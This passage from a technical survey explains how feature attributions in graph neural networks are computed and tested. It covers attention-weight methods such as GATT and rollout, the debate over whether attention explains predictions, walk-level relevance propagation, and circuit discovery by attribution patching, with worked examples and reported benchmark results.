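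Deleting p raises the weights of q and r to 0.25 and 0.75 and the feature from 1.3 to 3.25. Replacing p's message with zeros while keeping its weight changes nothing, since its projected message is already zero. Node p lowers the feature by taking attention weight from q and r, and a contribution score doesn't measure this effect.

The ordinary gradient covers both effects. For a neighbour $u$ other than $v$ itself,

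$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_u}\sum_j \alpha_{vj}s_j = \alpha_{vu}\left[\frac{\partial s_u}{\partial h_u} + \left(s_u - \sum_j \alpha_{vj}s_j\right)\frac{\partial e_{vu}}{\partial h_u}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect through the message, and the second is the effect through the attention score. Some studies hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients, which removes the second term. Their gradients therefore leave out any influence a node has by drawing attention away from other nodes.

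### Combining the layers

A feature in a deeper layer depends on several sets of attention weights. The simplest way to combine them is to average each edge's weights over all layers and heads. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, note that explanation studies for graph networks have mostly used this average as a baseline. The average gives an edge the same score for every target node. It also includes weights that can't affect the target. In a two-layer network, an edge whose ends are one and two hops from the target can affect it only through the first layer, but the average also includes the edge's second-layer weight.

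El and colleagues multiply the weights instead. In their Attention Graphs, they first average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, then take the matrix product over the layers. Let $A^{l}_{wu}$ be the weight that node $w$ gives to node $u$ in layer $l$. For two layers, the score of node $u$ for target node $v$ is

$$(A^{2}A^{1})_{vu} = \sum_w A^{2}_{vw}\,A^{1}_{wu}$$

If $v$ gives $w$ a weight of 0.5, and $w$ gave $u$ a weight of 0.4 in the previous layer, that route adds 0.2. In the earlier a–b–c chain, every node averages over itself and its neighbours, which is the same as attention with equal weights. The matrix product for node a therefore equals the gradients found earlier, and it also ranks node c last even though c contributes a lot.

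If the attention stays fixed and the layers have no nonlinearity, the missing part is easy to restore:

$$f_k(v) = \sum_u (A^{2}A^{1})_{vu}\;\, w_k \cdot W^{2}W^{1}x_u$$

This is attention times message over two layers, for a single head. In the chain, it gives the same contributions as gradient × input.

GATT, the method of Shin and colleagues, scores edges. It writes out the target's computation as a tree, with the target node at the root and the nodes that feed it one level below, down to the input layer. The same edge can appear in this tree several times. At each appearance, GATT multiplies the edge's weight by all the weights between it and the root, and it then adds up the results. For the edge from $u$ to $w$ in a network with $L$ layers,

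$$\phi^{v}_{u \to w} = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\left(A^{L}\cdots A^{m+1}\right)_{vw}\,A^{m}_{wu}$$

where the product in brackets is the identity matrix when $m = L$. Shin and colleagues give an example from a two-layer network with node 27 as the target. The edge from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.25 in the last layer, where it leads straight to the root. It also has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, but node 27 gives its own embedding a weight of only 0.25 in the last layer, so most of that message fades. The edge's score is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. A plain average of its two weights would be 0.575.

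Keeping only GATT's first-layer terms and summing them over all the edges that leave a node gives the matrix product. The remaining terms count messages in later layers, whose content comes from many nodes, so a high GATT score for an edge doesn't mean that the source node's input was important. The first-layer terms are therefore the right ones for a node map.

All these methods ignore skip connections, which transformers and many graph networks use to add a node's previous embedding to the output of the attention step. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) account for them by replacing each attention matrix $A$ with $0.5A + 0.5I$ before multiplying the matrices, a method known as attention rollout. Suppose a node gives itself a weight of 0.1 and its only neighbour 0.9. The correction changes these weights to 0.55 and 0.45, which reverses the ranking.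 The equal split is an assumption, because a layer may add much more or much less than the skip connection carries.

| Method | How it combines layers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Mean weight of each edge | Routes to the target, messages, skip connections, feed-forward layers |
| Attention Graphs | Mean over heads, product over layers | Messages, skip connections, feed-forward layers |
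| Rollout | Product after adding an equal share for the skip connection | Messages, actual size of the skip connection, feed-forward layers |
| GATT | Sum over the computation tree | Messages, separate skip connections, feed-forward layers |

Feed-forward layers are small networks that transform each node's embedding after the attention step. They don't move information between nodes, but they can switch a feature on or off. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the embeddings change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest. For the same reason, all four methods give every feature at a given node and layer the same map.

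### How well GATT predicts the effect of attention

Shin and colleagues tested GATT on networks that classify the nodes of seven real graphs, mostly citation networks and university web pages. They picked 100 target nodes in each graph. For each edge that could affect a target, they set its attention score to zero before the softmax and recorded the drop in the probability of the predicted class. They then compared these drops with the edges' attribution scores. They also measured how well the scores predicted whether the class would change, using the AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For two-layer networks on Cora, a citation graph, the results were:

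| | GATT | Averaging | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with confidence drop, GAT | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Correlation with confidence drop, GATv2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| AUROC for a changed class, GAT | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| AUROC for a changed class, GATv2 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Accounting for the routes helps. In a separate comparison on the same GAT, adding up an edge's weights wherever it appears in the tree, without multiplying by the later weights, still gave a correlation of 0.77. With three layers, the correlation for this simpler sum fell to 0.64, while the full method stayed at 0.86. The later weights matter more in deeper networks, which have longer routes.

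The test favours attention-based scores because it perturbs attention itself. As the derivative above shows, the effect of a small change in an attention score is proportional to the attention weight, so large weights tend to go with large effects even if we ignore the messages. Setting a score to zero also doesn't remove the edge, which keeps some weight and gains more if its score was negative. The results show that GATT predicts how this particular change affects the model's output. They don't show that it predicts the effect of deleting a node or changing its input, and the test didn't measure effects on any internal feature.

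The low correlations for GATv2 are a more serious problem because its attention is more flexible than GAT's. For two-layer GATv2 models, the correlation was at most 0.18 except on Cornell, a small graph of web pages, where it was 0.27. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to GAT's static ranking, which makes its attention more predictable. SuperGAT, another attention design, did little better on Cora, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.17 for its two variants and slightly negative rank correlations for both. GATT still identified which edges would change the predicted class, with an AUROC of 0.98, but its scores predicted the size of most effects poorly.

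Even the high correlations for GAT may depend on a few edges. On Arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, the ordinary correlation for a two-layer GAT was 0.78, but Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.20. A few influential edges can produce a high ordinary correlation even if the order of the rest is nearly random.

Shin and colleagues also compared GATT with gradient methods on two kinds of synthetic graph. BA-Shapes contains small house-shaped groups of nodes, and the edges of the house count as the correct explanation. In the infection graphs, the network predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between them. The AUROC now measures how well the scores separate the correct edges from the others in three-layer networks:

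| Network and graph | GATT | Averaging | Saliency | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, BA-Shapes | 0.959 | 0.798 | 0.956 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| GAT, infection | 0.998 | 0.879 | 0.824 | 0.895 | 0.947 |
| GATv2, BA-Shapes | 0.962 | 0.788 | 0.963 | 0.526 | 0.523 |
| GATv2, infection | 0.863 | 0.472 | 0.771 | 0.725 | 0.785 |

GATT was about level with saliency on the houses and better than all three gradient methods on the infection graphs. FastDnX, which trains a simpler copy of the network, did best on the houses, scoring 0.99, but was close to chance on the infection graphs for GATv2. These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The infection task also suits GATT because it involves passing a signal along a chain of edges, and a feature that responds to the absence of something has no such path.

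### Similar accuracy, different attention

El and colleagues used Attention Graphs to compare networks that differ in how much the graph constrains attention. In one design, every node could attend to every other, regardless of the graph's structure. Another also allowed attention between all nodes but added a bonus for nodes that were close together. Both had one or two layers and one or two heads.

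On three graphs of university web pages, the two designs reached similar accuracy. The comparison for two layers and two heads includes the overlap between the strongest attention links and the edges of the input graph, measured as an F1 score with a maximum of 100:

| Graph | Accuracy, distance bonus | Accuracy, unguided | Overlap, distance bonus | Overlap, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 0.62 | 0.70 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
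| Texas | 0.75 | 0.77 | 47.1 | 3.0 |
| Wisconsin | 0.78 | 0.81 | 41.1 | 1.5 |
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.69 | 37.9 | 0.3 |

With the bonus, nodes attended largely to themselves. Without it, a few "reference nodes" received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the network without the bonus classifies a page by comparing it with these reference pages, and conclude that networks with similar accuracy can use different algorithms. On Cora, where papers mostly cite papers on the same topic, the network without the bonus was much less accurate, so the Cora results provide little evidence about how equally accurate networks differ.

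The attention patterns differ, but they are weaker evidence about the algorithms. A reference node could, like p in the earlier example, have a large weight but a message that adds nothing to the feature in question. Heavy attention to such a node would leave the embedding almost unchanged. Strong self-attention is also hard to interpret, because these networks' skip connections pass on a node's own embedding whatever the attention does. To test the comparison idea, one could replace the reference nodes' messages and see whether the predictions change.

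Averaging the heads can also hide differences. If one head gives two nodes weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each, which is wrong for any feature that depends on only one head. El and colleagues found positive correlations between heads, strongest where nodes could attend only to their neighbours and weakest in the unguided design. Averaging is therefore riskiest in the unguided design, where attention is least constrained. El and colleagues acknowledge that a single matrix may oversimplify the model and that the product misses nonlinear effects.

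### Weighting attention by gradients

Raw attention ignores the target, and one remedy is to multiply each weight by the target's gradient with respect to it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, developed a widely used version for transformers that process images and text. *DEX-AR* (2026) writes its update rule as

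$$\bar{A}^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_h A_h^{l} \odot \frac{\partial T}{\partial A_h^{l}}\right), \qquad R^{l} = R^{l-1} + \bar{A}^{l}R^{l-1}$$

Here $h$ indexes the heads, $T$ is the target, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, so each node is initially relevant only to itself. The standalone term $R^{l-1}$ represents the skip connection.

In the published method, $T$ is a model output. To explain a feature instead, one sets $T = f_k(v)$, uses only the layers up to the feature's layer, and reads the scores from row $v$ of the final matrix. The basic idea is not limited to transformers. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) lists the product of attention and its gradient among the methods that suit any model with attention, which would include GAT.

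The example with p, q and r shows what the gradient adds. Feature 1 is $\sum_u \alpha_{vu}s_u$, so its derivative with respect to the weight $\alpha_{vu}$ is the projected message $s_u$. Multiplying each message by its weight gives 0, 0.1 and 1.2, the contributions found earlier. This derivative assumes each weight can change independently. The derivative of −0.78 for p was taken with respect to its score before the softmax, and raising that score raises p's weight and lowers the others.

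In an earlier layer, the same product measures how much the message on one edge contributes to the target, using the gradient through all later steps. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that this gradient covers the nonlinear processing that rollout misses. The gradient is still local, though, and vanishes if the feature is saturated.

The outer ReLU removes negative terms. For feature 2, it would hide that r lowers the activation by 0.3. The rule is therefore a poor choice, like guided backpropagation, for a feature that depends on something being absent.

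*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) raises a deeper objection to this rule, known as GAE. Gradient weighting turns each attention entry from a proportion into a contribution in the units of the output (for example, metres for a distance). Multiplying these contributions across layers makes no sense, because the gradient for an early layer already includes the effect of later layers. The rule also applies gradient weights to the attention but not to the skip connections.

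For internal features, this means that the ranking of nodes can depend on the feature's scale. For example, a direct neighbour might score 0.2, while a node two hops away scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 from the product of two layers. Doubling the feature's scale doubles every weighted entry, so the neighbour then scores 0.4 and the distant node scores 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6. The ranking has reversed even though the network is the same. The scale of a neuron or a sparse autoencoder latent is largely arbitrary, so a ranking that depends on it is of little use.

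A simple alternative avoids the repeated multiplication. For each node $u$, one adds up the signed, gradient-weighted entries for its messages in the first layer only:

$$\sum_h\sum_w A^{1}_{h,wu}\,\frac{\partial f_k(v)}{\partial A^{1}_{h,wu}}$$

The later layers affect the scores only through the gradient, and doubling the feature doubles every score. If the first layer has a skip connection, that connection needs its own term. The scores are essentially gradient × input applied to the first layer's messages, so they share that method's weaknesses.

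Attention methods need further changes to work on networks that pass information between different kinds of nodes. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) notes that the main methods assume a stack of square attention matrices that the model evaluates once. A weather model whose mesh nodes attend to the points of a separate grid would have a rectangular matrix, and one can't add the identity matrix to it.

### The debate in language processing

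Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed that if it does, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested models in which a recurrent network processes a text in both directions and gives each word an embedding that reflects its context. Attention then combines these embeddings into a prediction.

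Attention weights agreed poorly with both the gradients and the effect of deleting each word. In film reviews, Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and deletion. Gradients and deletion usually agreed better with each other than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients but not in the deletion test, which gave similar results.

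They also searched for alternative attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with the same prediction. Such alternatives were common. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are strong evidence for a positive answer and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

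Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, after training, without showing that any single model would produce them. A model that reduces about 179 words to one number will also, unsurprisingly, give the same answer for many weightings. Above all, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

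They proposed stricter tests, one of which replaces the learned attention with equal weights. On a set of news articles, the F1 score was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 without it, so they dropped the task, reasoning that attention does not explain a model's predictions if the model doesn't need it. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models from different random starts to see how much attention varies from the random start alone.

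Another test used the attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. This suggests that the attention weights contain information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights usually changed less than in the earlier search. When they gave these weights to the simpler model, its score on film reviews fell to 0.700. They concluded that trained attention is meaningful and can support a plausible explanation, but that their results are a reason for caution about treating it as the only faithful one.

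In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention increases people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, using only tasks where attention agrees well with measures of importance. They concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation even in these tasks. This counts against using attention maps to persuade users, but it doesn't show whether the maps match the model's computation.

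Much of the argument also applies to graph features. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the poor agreement because it mixes the words before attention acts on them. When they replaced it with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ for film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Message passing also mixes nodes, but first-layer attention in a graph network acts on inputs that are still separate, so its weights are easier to interpret than those of later layers.

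Different attention weights can also give a graph feature the same activation. For messages of 0, 1 and 4, weights of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give feature 1 the same activation of 1.3 as the original weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, but they change feature 2 from 0.9 to −0.1. Many sets of weights can preserve a single feature, but far fewer preserve the full embedding, especially at an atom with only two or three neighbours. Graph transformers, where a node may attend to thousands of others, are closer to long texts in this respect.

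The equal-weights test is easy to apply to graphs, and its results cast some doubt on Cora as a test case. El and colleagues compared networks that learned their attention weights with networks that used fixed weights over the same neighbours. The fixed weights depended only on the nodes' numbers of neighbours. With two layers and one head, accuracy on Cora was 0.86 with fixed weights and 0.87 with learned ones. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia articles, it was 0.43 and 0.60. These networks differ from the GATs that Shin and colleagues studied, but if learned attention adds as little to those GATs on Cora, GATT's correlation of 0.85 may be due in large part to the shape of the computation tree. Running GATT with equal weights in the same tree would show how much the learned attention contributes.

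## Walks and circuits: how a node's contribution reaches a feature

In the a–b–c chain with inputs 0, 3 and 6, node b contributes 1.25 to the feature at a after two layers, and node c contributes 1.0. These scores leave out the route. In each layer a contribution either moves to a neighbour or stays where it is, and the sequence of nodes it visits is called a walk. Three walks account for the whole activation of 2.25:

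| Walk | Weight in layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 | Input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b→a→a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| b→b→a | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| c→b→a | 1/3 | 1/2 | 6 | 1.0 |

Node b's score combines two walks, while c's comes from one. In the last layer, 1.5 of the 2.25 arrives from b, but two thirds of that started at c. Node b is therefore both a source and a relay, and a node map shows only its contribution as a source.

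### Passing relevance back along a walk

GNN-LRP, which Schnake and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives every walk a score. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the target's value and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each one supplied. Ordinary LRP merges everything that reaches a node before going back another layer. GNN-LRP keeps the amounts for different walks separate:

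$$R_i(u \to m \to \cdots) = \sum_j \frac{P_{mu}\, h_{u,i}\, w^{\uparrow}_{ij}}{\sum_{u',i'} P_{mu'}\, h_{u',i'}\, w^{\uparrow}_{i'j}}\; R_j(m \to \cdots), \qquad w^{\uparrow} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

Here $u$ and $m$ are nodes in consecutive layers, $i$ and $j$ are entries of their embeddings, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from entry $i$ to entry $j$. With $\gamma = 0$, the fraction is the share of entry $j$'s input at $m$ that came from entry $i$ at $u$. The walk's score is the sum of the relevance over the input entries of its first node.

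In the chain, the 2.25 at a splits into 0.75 from a's first-layer value and 1.5 from b's. The first-layer value at a came entirely from b, so the walk b→a→a gets the 0.75. The 1.5 splits between b and c in the ratio of their inputs, 3 to 6, so b→b→a gets 0.5 and c→b→a gets 1.0.

Schnake and colleagues explained model outputs. To explain a feature instead, we start at the feature's layer and assign relevance $w_{k,j}h_{v,j}$ to entry $j$ at node $v$ and zero to every other node. These starting values add up to $f_k(v)$.

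The setting $\gamma$ controls how the rule treats opposing inputs. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives +3 from one input and −2 from another. With $\gamma = 0$, the inputs are assigned relevances of 3 and −2. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive weight counts double, so the relevances become 6/4 and −2/4, or 1.5 and −0.5. Raising $\gamma$ steadies the scores in deep networks, where large positive and negative terms can nearly cancel. It also understates real suppression, so a small $\gamma$ is safer for a feature that depends on something being absent.

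With $\gamma = 0$, the rule is gradient × input applied one step at a time, and the walk scores are higher-order gradients with respect to the graph. The weights $P$ appear in every layer, so a two-layer network multiplies two of them along each walk. For c→b→a, the second derivative of the feature with respect to the two weights is c's input, 6. Multiplying this by the weights, 1/3 and 1/2, gives the walk's score of 1.0. Schnake and colleagues proved that in a $T$-layer network with piecewise linear functions and no constant terms, the products of exactly $T$ edge weights account for the entire output. With positive $\gamma$, the scores are no longer exact derivatives of the network.

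### From walks to nodes and subgraphs

A node's ordinary score is the sum of the walks that start at it, which for b is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. Adding up all the walks that stay inside a chosen subgraph gives 1.25 for {a, b} but 0 for {a, c}, because c can reach a only through b. Adding the node scores of a and c would give 1.0 and hide this dependence. *Peering inside the black box* (2024) uses the same kind of sum to find the relevance of groups of particles in neural network potentials, which model the energy of a physical system.

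Schnake and colleagues tested whether this extra detail helps by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order each explanation suggested. They averaged the model's output as nodes were added, so a higher score means the important nodes came earlier. On a GIN trained on synthetic graphs, LRP scored 3.92 with walks and 3.60 with nodes, while a random order scored 1.39. On a network that judges the sentiment of sentences, LRP scored 20.05 with walks and 19.58 with nodes. GNNExplainer, which searches for a small set of important edges, scored slightly higher on that network, at 20.23. Walks therefore help to explain outputs, though the gain over node scores was modest in these two cases.

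*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) scores an edge separately in each layer. In the chain, the edge from b to a has a score of 0.75 in the first layer and 1.5 in the second. The paper proves that, in a linear network, this score equals the drop in the output when the edge is removed from that layer alone and the other edges' weights stay unchanged. With ReLUs the two may differ, but they remained very similar in every layer on a task of predicting distances from infected nodes.

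### Too many walks to list

The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. GraphCast's mesh averages eight incoming edges per node, and with eight choices at each step, about 17 million walks lead to one node in layer 8. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compute a subgraph's total without listing the walks. At each step back, the algorithm adds up the relevance at each node in the subgraph and discards any relevance outside it. For {a, b}, it starts with 2.25 at a and splits this into 0.75 at a and 1.5 at b. It then keeps 1.25 at b's input and discards the 1.0 that leads to c.

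The total is the same as from adding up the walks one by one, but the cost grows only linearly with depth. For subgraphs of five nodes in synthetic graphs of 25, the computation times were:

| Network | Adding up every walk | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| GIN, 3 layers | 224 ms | 4.2 ms |
| GIN, 5 layers | 6,070 ms | 6.4 ms |
| GIN, 7 layers | 142,000 ms | 9.8 ms |

The implementation needs one forward and one backward pass. It adapts the forward pass to the LRP rule and treats the embeddings of nodes outside the subgraph as constants, so no gradient passes through them. Allowing only one node per layer gives the score of a single walk. Neither version requires the target to be a class score, so both would also work for $f_k(v)$.

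A subgraph that omits $v$ always scores zero, since every walk to the feature ends at $v$. Xiong and colleagues also describe a version that gives reduced weight to walks through nodes outside the subgraph, multiplying a walk's score by a factor $\alpha$ for each outside node. The subgraph {c} would then get $\alpha^2 \times 1.0$ from the walk c→b→a. On the synthetic graphs, where everything outside the important group is random, the best $\alpha$ was close to zero. On molecules and sentences, a larger $\alpha$ sometimes ranked the nodes better.

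Replacing the sum with a maximum finds the most important walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) does this with the max-product algorithm, a standard way to find the most likely sequence in a probabilistic model. In the chain, the search keeps only the best route from each node to the target. From b, it keeps the route through a, which contributes 0.75, and drops the route that stays at b, which contributes 0.5. The best walk overall is c→b→a, at 1.0, even though b has the highest node score. A list of top walks can rank sources differently from a node map because it doesn't add up routes that start at the same node.

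This search is exact for walks through individual neurons if it ranks them by absolute score and checks the signs afterwards. Finding the top walks through nodes is harder because each node-level score is a sum over many neuron-level walks. One partial walk may produce a large value in the first entry of an embedding and another in the second, and which is better depends on the entries the rest of the walk uses. Xiong and colleagues approximate the search by averaging over neurons when choosing each node. This method reliably found the true top walks with $\gamma \ge 0.2$ but did poorly with $\gamma = 0$, which is equivalent to gradient × input.

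They tested the approximation on a four-layer network that predicted who would become infected in simulated epidemics among 1,000 people. The top five walks included the true chain of infection 94.22 per cent of the time. Finding the top 25 walks took 1.2 seconds, while scoring every walk would have taken more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

He, Rafiey and colleagues later presented an exact search for node walks that sums over neurons only at the last layer. On a similar infection task, the top walk matched the true path in 99.07 per cent of cases, against 91.12 per cent for the approximation, and both took about eight seconds. Because the comparison used the infection paths as the correct answer, it shows that the walks were plausible but doesn't confirm that each was the highest-scoring walk in the network. The exactness theorem also does not cover networks with skip connections.

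### MINAR and attribution patching

Node walks show which nodes a contribution passes through, but not which neurons carry it. MINAR, which He and colleagues published in February 2026, looks for circuits, small sets of connections between neurons that reproduce a network's behaviour. It adapts activation patching, a method from language model research in which researchers run a model on a clean and a corrupted input, swap part of the computation between the runs and measure how the output changes. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each connection tested. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

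MINAR's corrupted graph has the same nodes and edges as the clean one but different node and edge inputs, so every activation has a counterpart. The score for the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

$$\mathrm{EAP}_{(i,j)}(G,G') = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\left(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\right)\frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\,\mathcal{L}\left(\Phi_v(G), \Phi_v(G')\right)$$

where $z_i^v$ and $z_i'^{\,v}$ are neuron $i$'s clean and corrupted activations at node $v$, $\psi_j$ is the output of neuron $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two predictions at $v$. He and colleagues average the score over many pairs of graphs and then take its absolute value. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, as integrated gradients do. They used 20 points, which takes about 20 times as long.

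To build the circuit, MINAR takes the highest-scoring connection, finds the input-to-output path through it that has the largest total score, and adds the whole path. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring connection not yet included. Adding whole paths ensures that the circuit runs from input to output, whereas choosing only the top connections could leave gaps.

The main test was a network trained to imitate the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest distances from a source node. At each step, every node adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the edge between them and takes the smallest sum. To corrupt the graphs, He and colleagues set all edge lengths to zero and swapped the input values of the source and the other nodes. MINAR reduced 18,240 connections to a circuit of 10 parameters, the theoretical minimum. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.0545, compared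 with 0.0578 for the full network. With the circuit removed, the network had an error of about 21,871.

This is strong evidence for the circuit but weaker evidence for attribution patching. Ranking connections by the size of their weights, without using any graph, found the same 10 parameters, probably because training had penalised large weights and left few in use. Only the weight gradient, which scores each connection by the derivative of the loss with respect to its weight, failed to reach the minimum and needed 12 connections.

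The ranking changed in a larger network, which had 99,712 connections and was trained on seven graph algorithms at once. Weight size was usually the worst method there, and the weight gradient often beat both forms of attribution patching.

Circuits can also reveal that a network uses one feature for two tasks. He and colleagues trained another network to compute distances and to decide whether a node was reachable from the source. The circuit for both tasks had 11 connections and was almost identical to the circuit for distances alone. The reachability output was −0.2927 times a neuron representing distance, plus 2.6463, so the network classified a node as reachable when that neuron was below about 9. It classified every test node correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal this shortcut.

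These circuits don't identify the important nodes, because the formula averages over nodes. Averaging can also hide a neuron that matters. If a connection scores +2 at one node and −2 at another, the mean is 0, even if the absolute value is taken afterwards. Taking absolute values at each node first would avoid the cancellation but lose the direction of each effect. Networks trained from different random starts also had circuits that worked in the same way but used different neurons.

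### Tracing one feature at one node

Walk scores and attribution patching could be combined to trace a single feature at a single node. The following is a construction from the published methods, not a published result. It keeps the clean and corrupted graphs but uses $f_k(v)$ as the target and drops the average over nodes. The score for a connection from neuron $i$ at node $u$ to neuron $j$ at node $m$ in the next layer is

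$$s_{(u,i)\to(m,j)} = \left(z_i^{u} - z_i'^{\,u}\right)\frac{\partial z_j^{m}}{\partial z_i^{u}}\,\frac{\partial f_k(v)}{\partial z_j^{m}}$$

We subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, so the score is positive when the clean input raises the feature. The middle factor, which MINAR's formula leaves out, measures how strongly this connection carries a change from $u$ to $m$. Summing the scores over neurons gives the flow between two nodes, and summing them over nodes gives a neuron circuit for this one feature.

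Suppose we corrupt the a–b–c chain by changing c's input from 6 to 0. The feature at a falls from 2.25 to 1.25. In the first layer, b falls from 3 to 1, c falls from 4.5 to 1.5, and a stays the same. The step from c to b scores 6 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1.0, which accounts for the whole drop. The step from c to itself scores 0, because the feature at a doesn't use c's first-layer value. But c's first-layer value changes more than b's, so a map of changed activations would wrongly highlight c over b.

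Longer walks need one derivative per layer, and there are again too many walks to list. Masking nodes, as in the subgraph method, would give the total contribution for a chosen region, and a max-product search could help find the main walks. For GraphCast's cyclone latent, one could compare a day with a storm to a day without one and measure how much of the difference in the latent's activation passes through mesh nodes near the eye. GraphCast also keeps embeddings for its edges, so a complete trace would have to include those.

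The corrupted graph is the baseline, so anything that doesn't change between the two graphs scores zero. If both weather snapshots have the same sea-surface temperature, for instance, that input scores zero even if the cyclone latent depends on warm water. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in a language model with 425,984 latents, only about 10,700 to 31,100 per example differed between the clean and corrupted inputs and could get a score.

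Gradients can also give a poor estimate of a large change's effect. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the factors LRP uses to pass relevance back. The paper compares both methods with actual activation patching in language models, on a task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 using gradients and 0.956 using RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP's attention rule holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't account for how nodes compete for attention. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead of LRP.

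The final check on any estimate is to rerun the network with the corrupted activations at the suspected nodes and measure $f_k(v)$. Rerunning can be faster than estimating. In Li's November 2026 study of sparse autoencoders in language models, rerunning part of the model for 48 changes took 2.9 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the most accurate single-gradient method took 10.3 milliseconds.

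### Gradients between latents

A circuit of individual neurons can be hard to interpret, and sparse autoencoder latents are an alternative. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 latents accounted for most of a small language model's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. In a graph network, the effect of latent $i$ at node $u$ on the encoder score of latent $j$ at node $v$ in the next layer would be

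$$e_j^{\top}\,\frac{\partial h_v^{l+1}}{\partial h_u^{l}}\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the first latent's decoder direction and $e_j$ is the second latent's encoder row. Li studied the same product in language models, but only between layers at one word position, with every other position held fixed. The study didn't test graph networks or any effect passing from one position to another, which would be the equivalent of a message between nodes.

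Even at a single position, these derivatives missed much of the change when different latents became active in the next layer. When switching off one latent changed which of the next layer's latents were active, those that became active or inactive accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the total squared change in that layer's latents. A circuit that includes only latents active on the clean graph would leave out those that become active when a node changes.

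Errors grow when a trace passes through latents in an intermediate layer. Li predicted the change in the middle layer's latents, converted it back into an embedding and used that to predict the third layer. The error was 0.884, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Choosing the active latents again at each stage raised the error to 0.999. Taking one derivative through both layers, without the conversion, cut it to 0.053. The conversion loses any change in the part of the embedding that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

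Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing the reconstruction errors from the main stream of embeddings severely disrupted the model's performance. A trace through a graph network should therefore carry the full embedding from node to node and use latents only to define the target or label the steps.

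## Tests on models whose rule is known

Any of the methods described so far can produce a map that misses the nodes an expert expects. The map alone doesn't show whether the method failed or the network relies on something else. Researchers first tried to distinguish these cases by training networks on tasks with a known answer, and later by setting a network's weights by hand.

### Planted motifs

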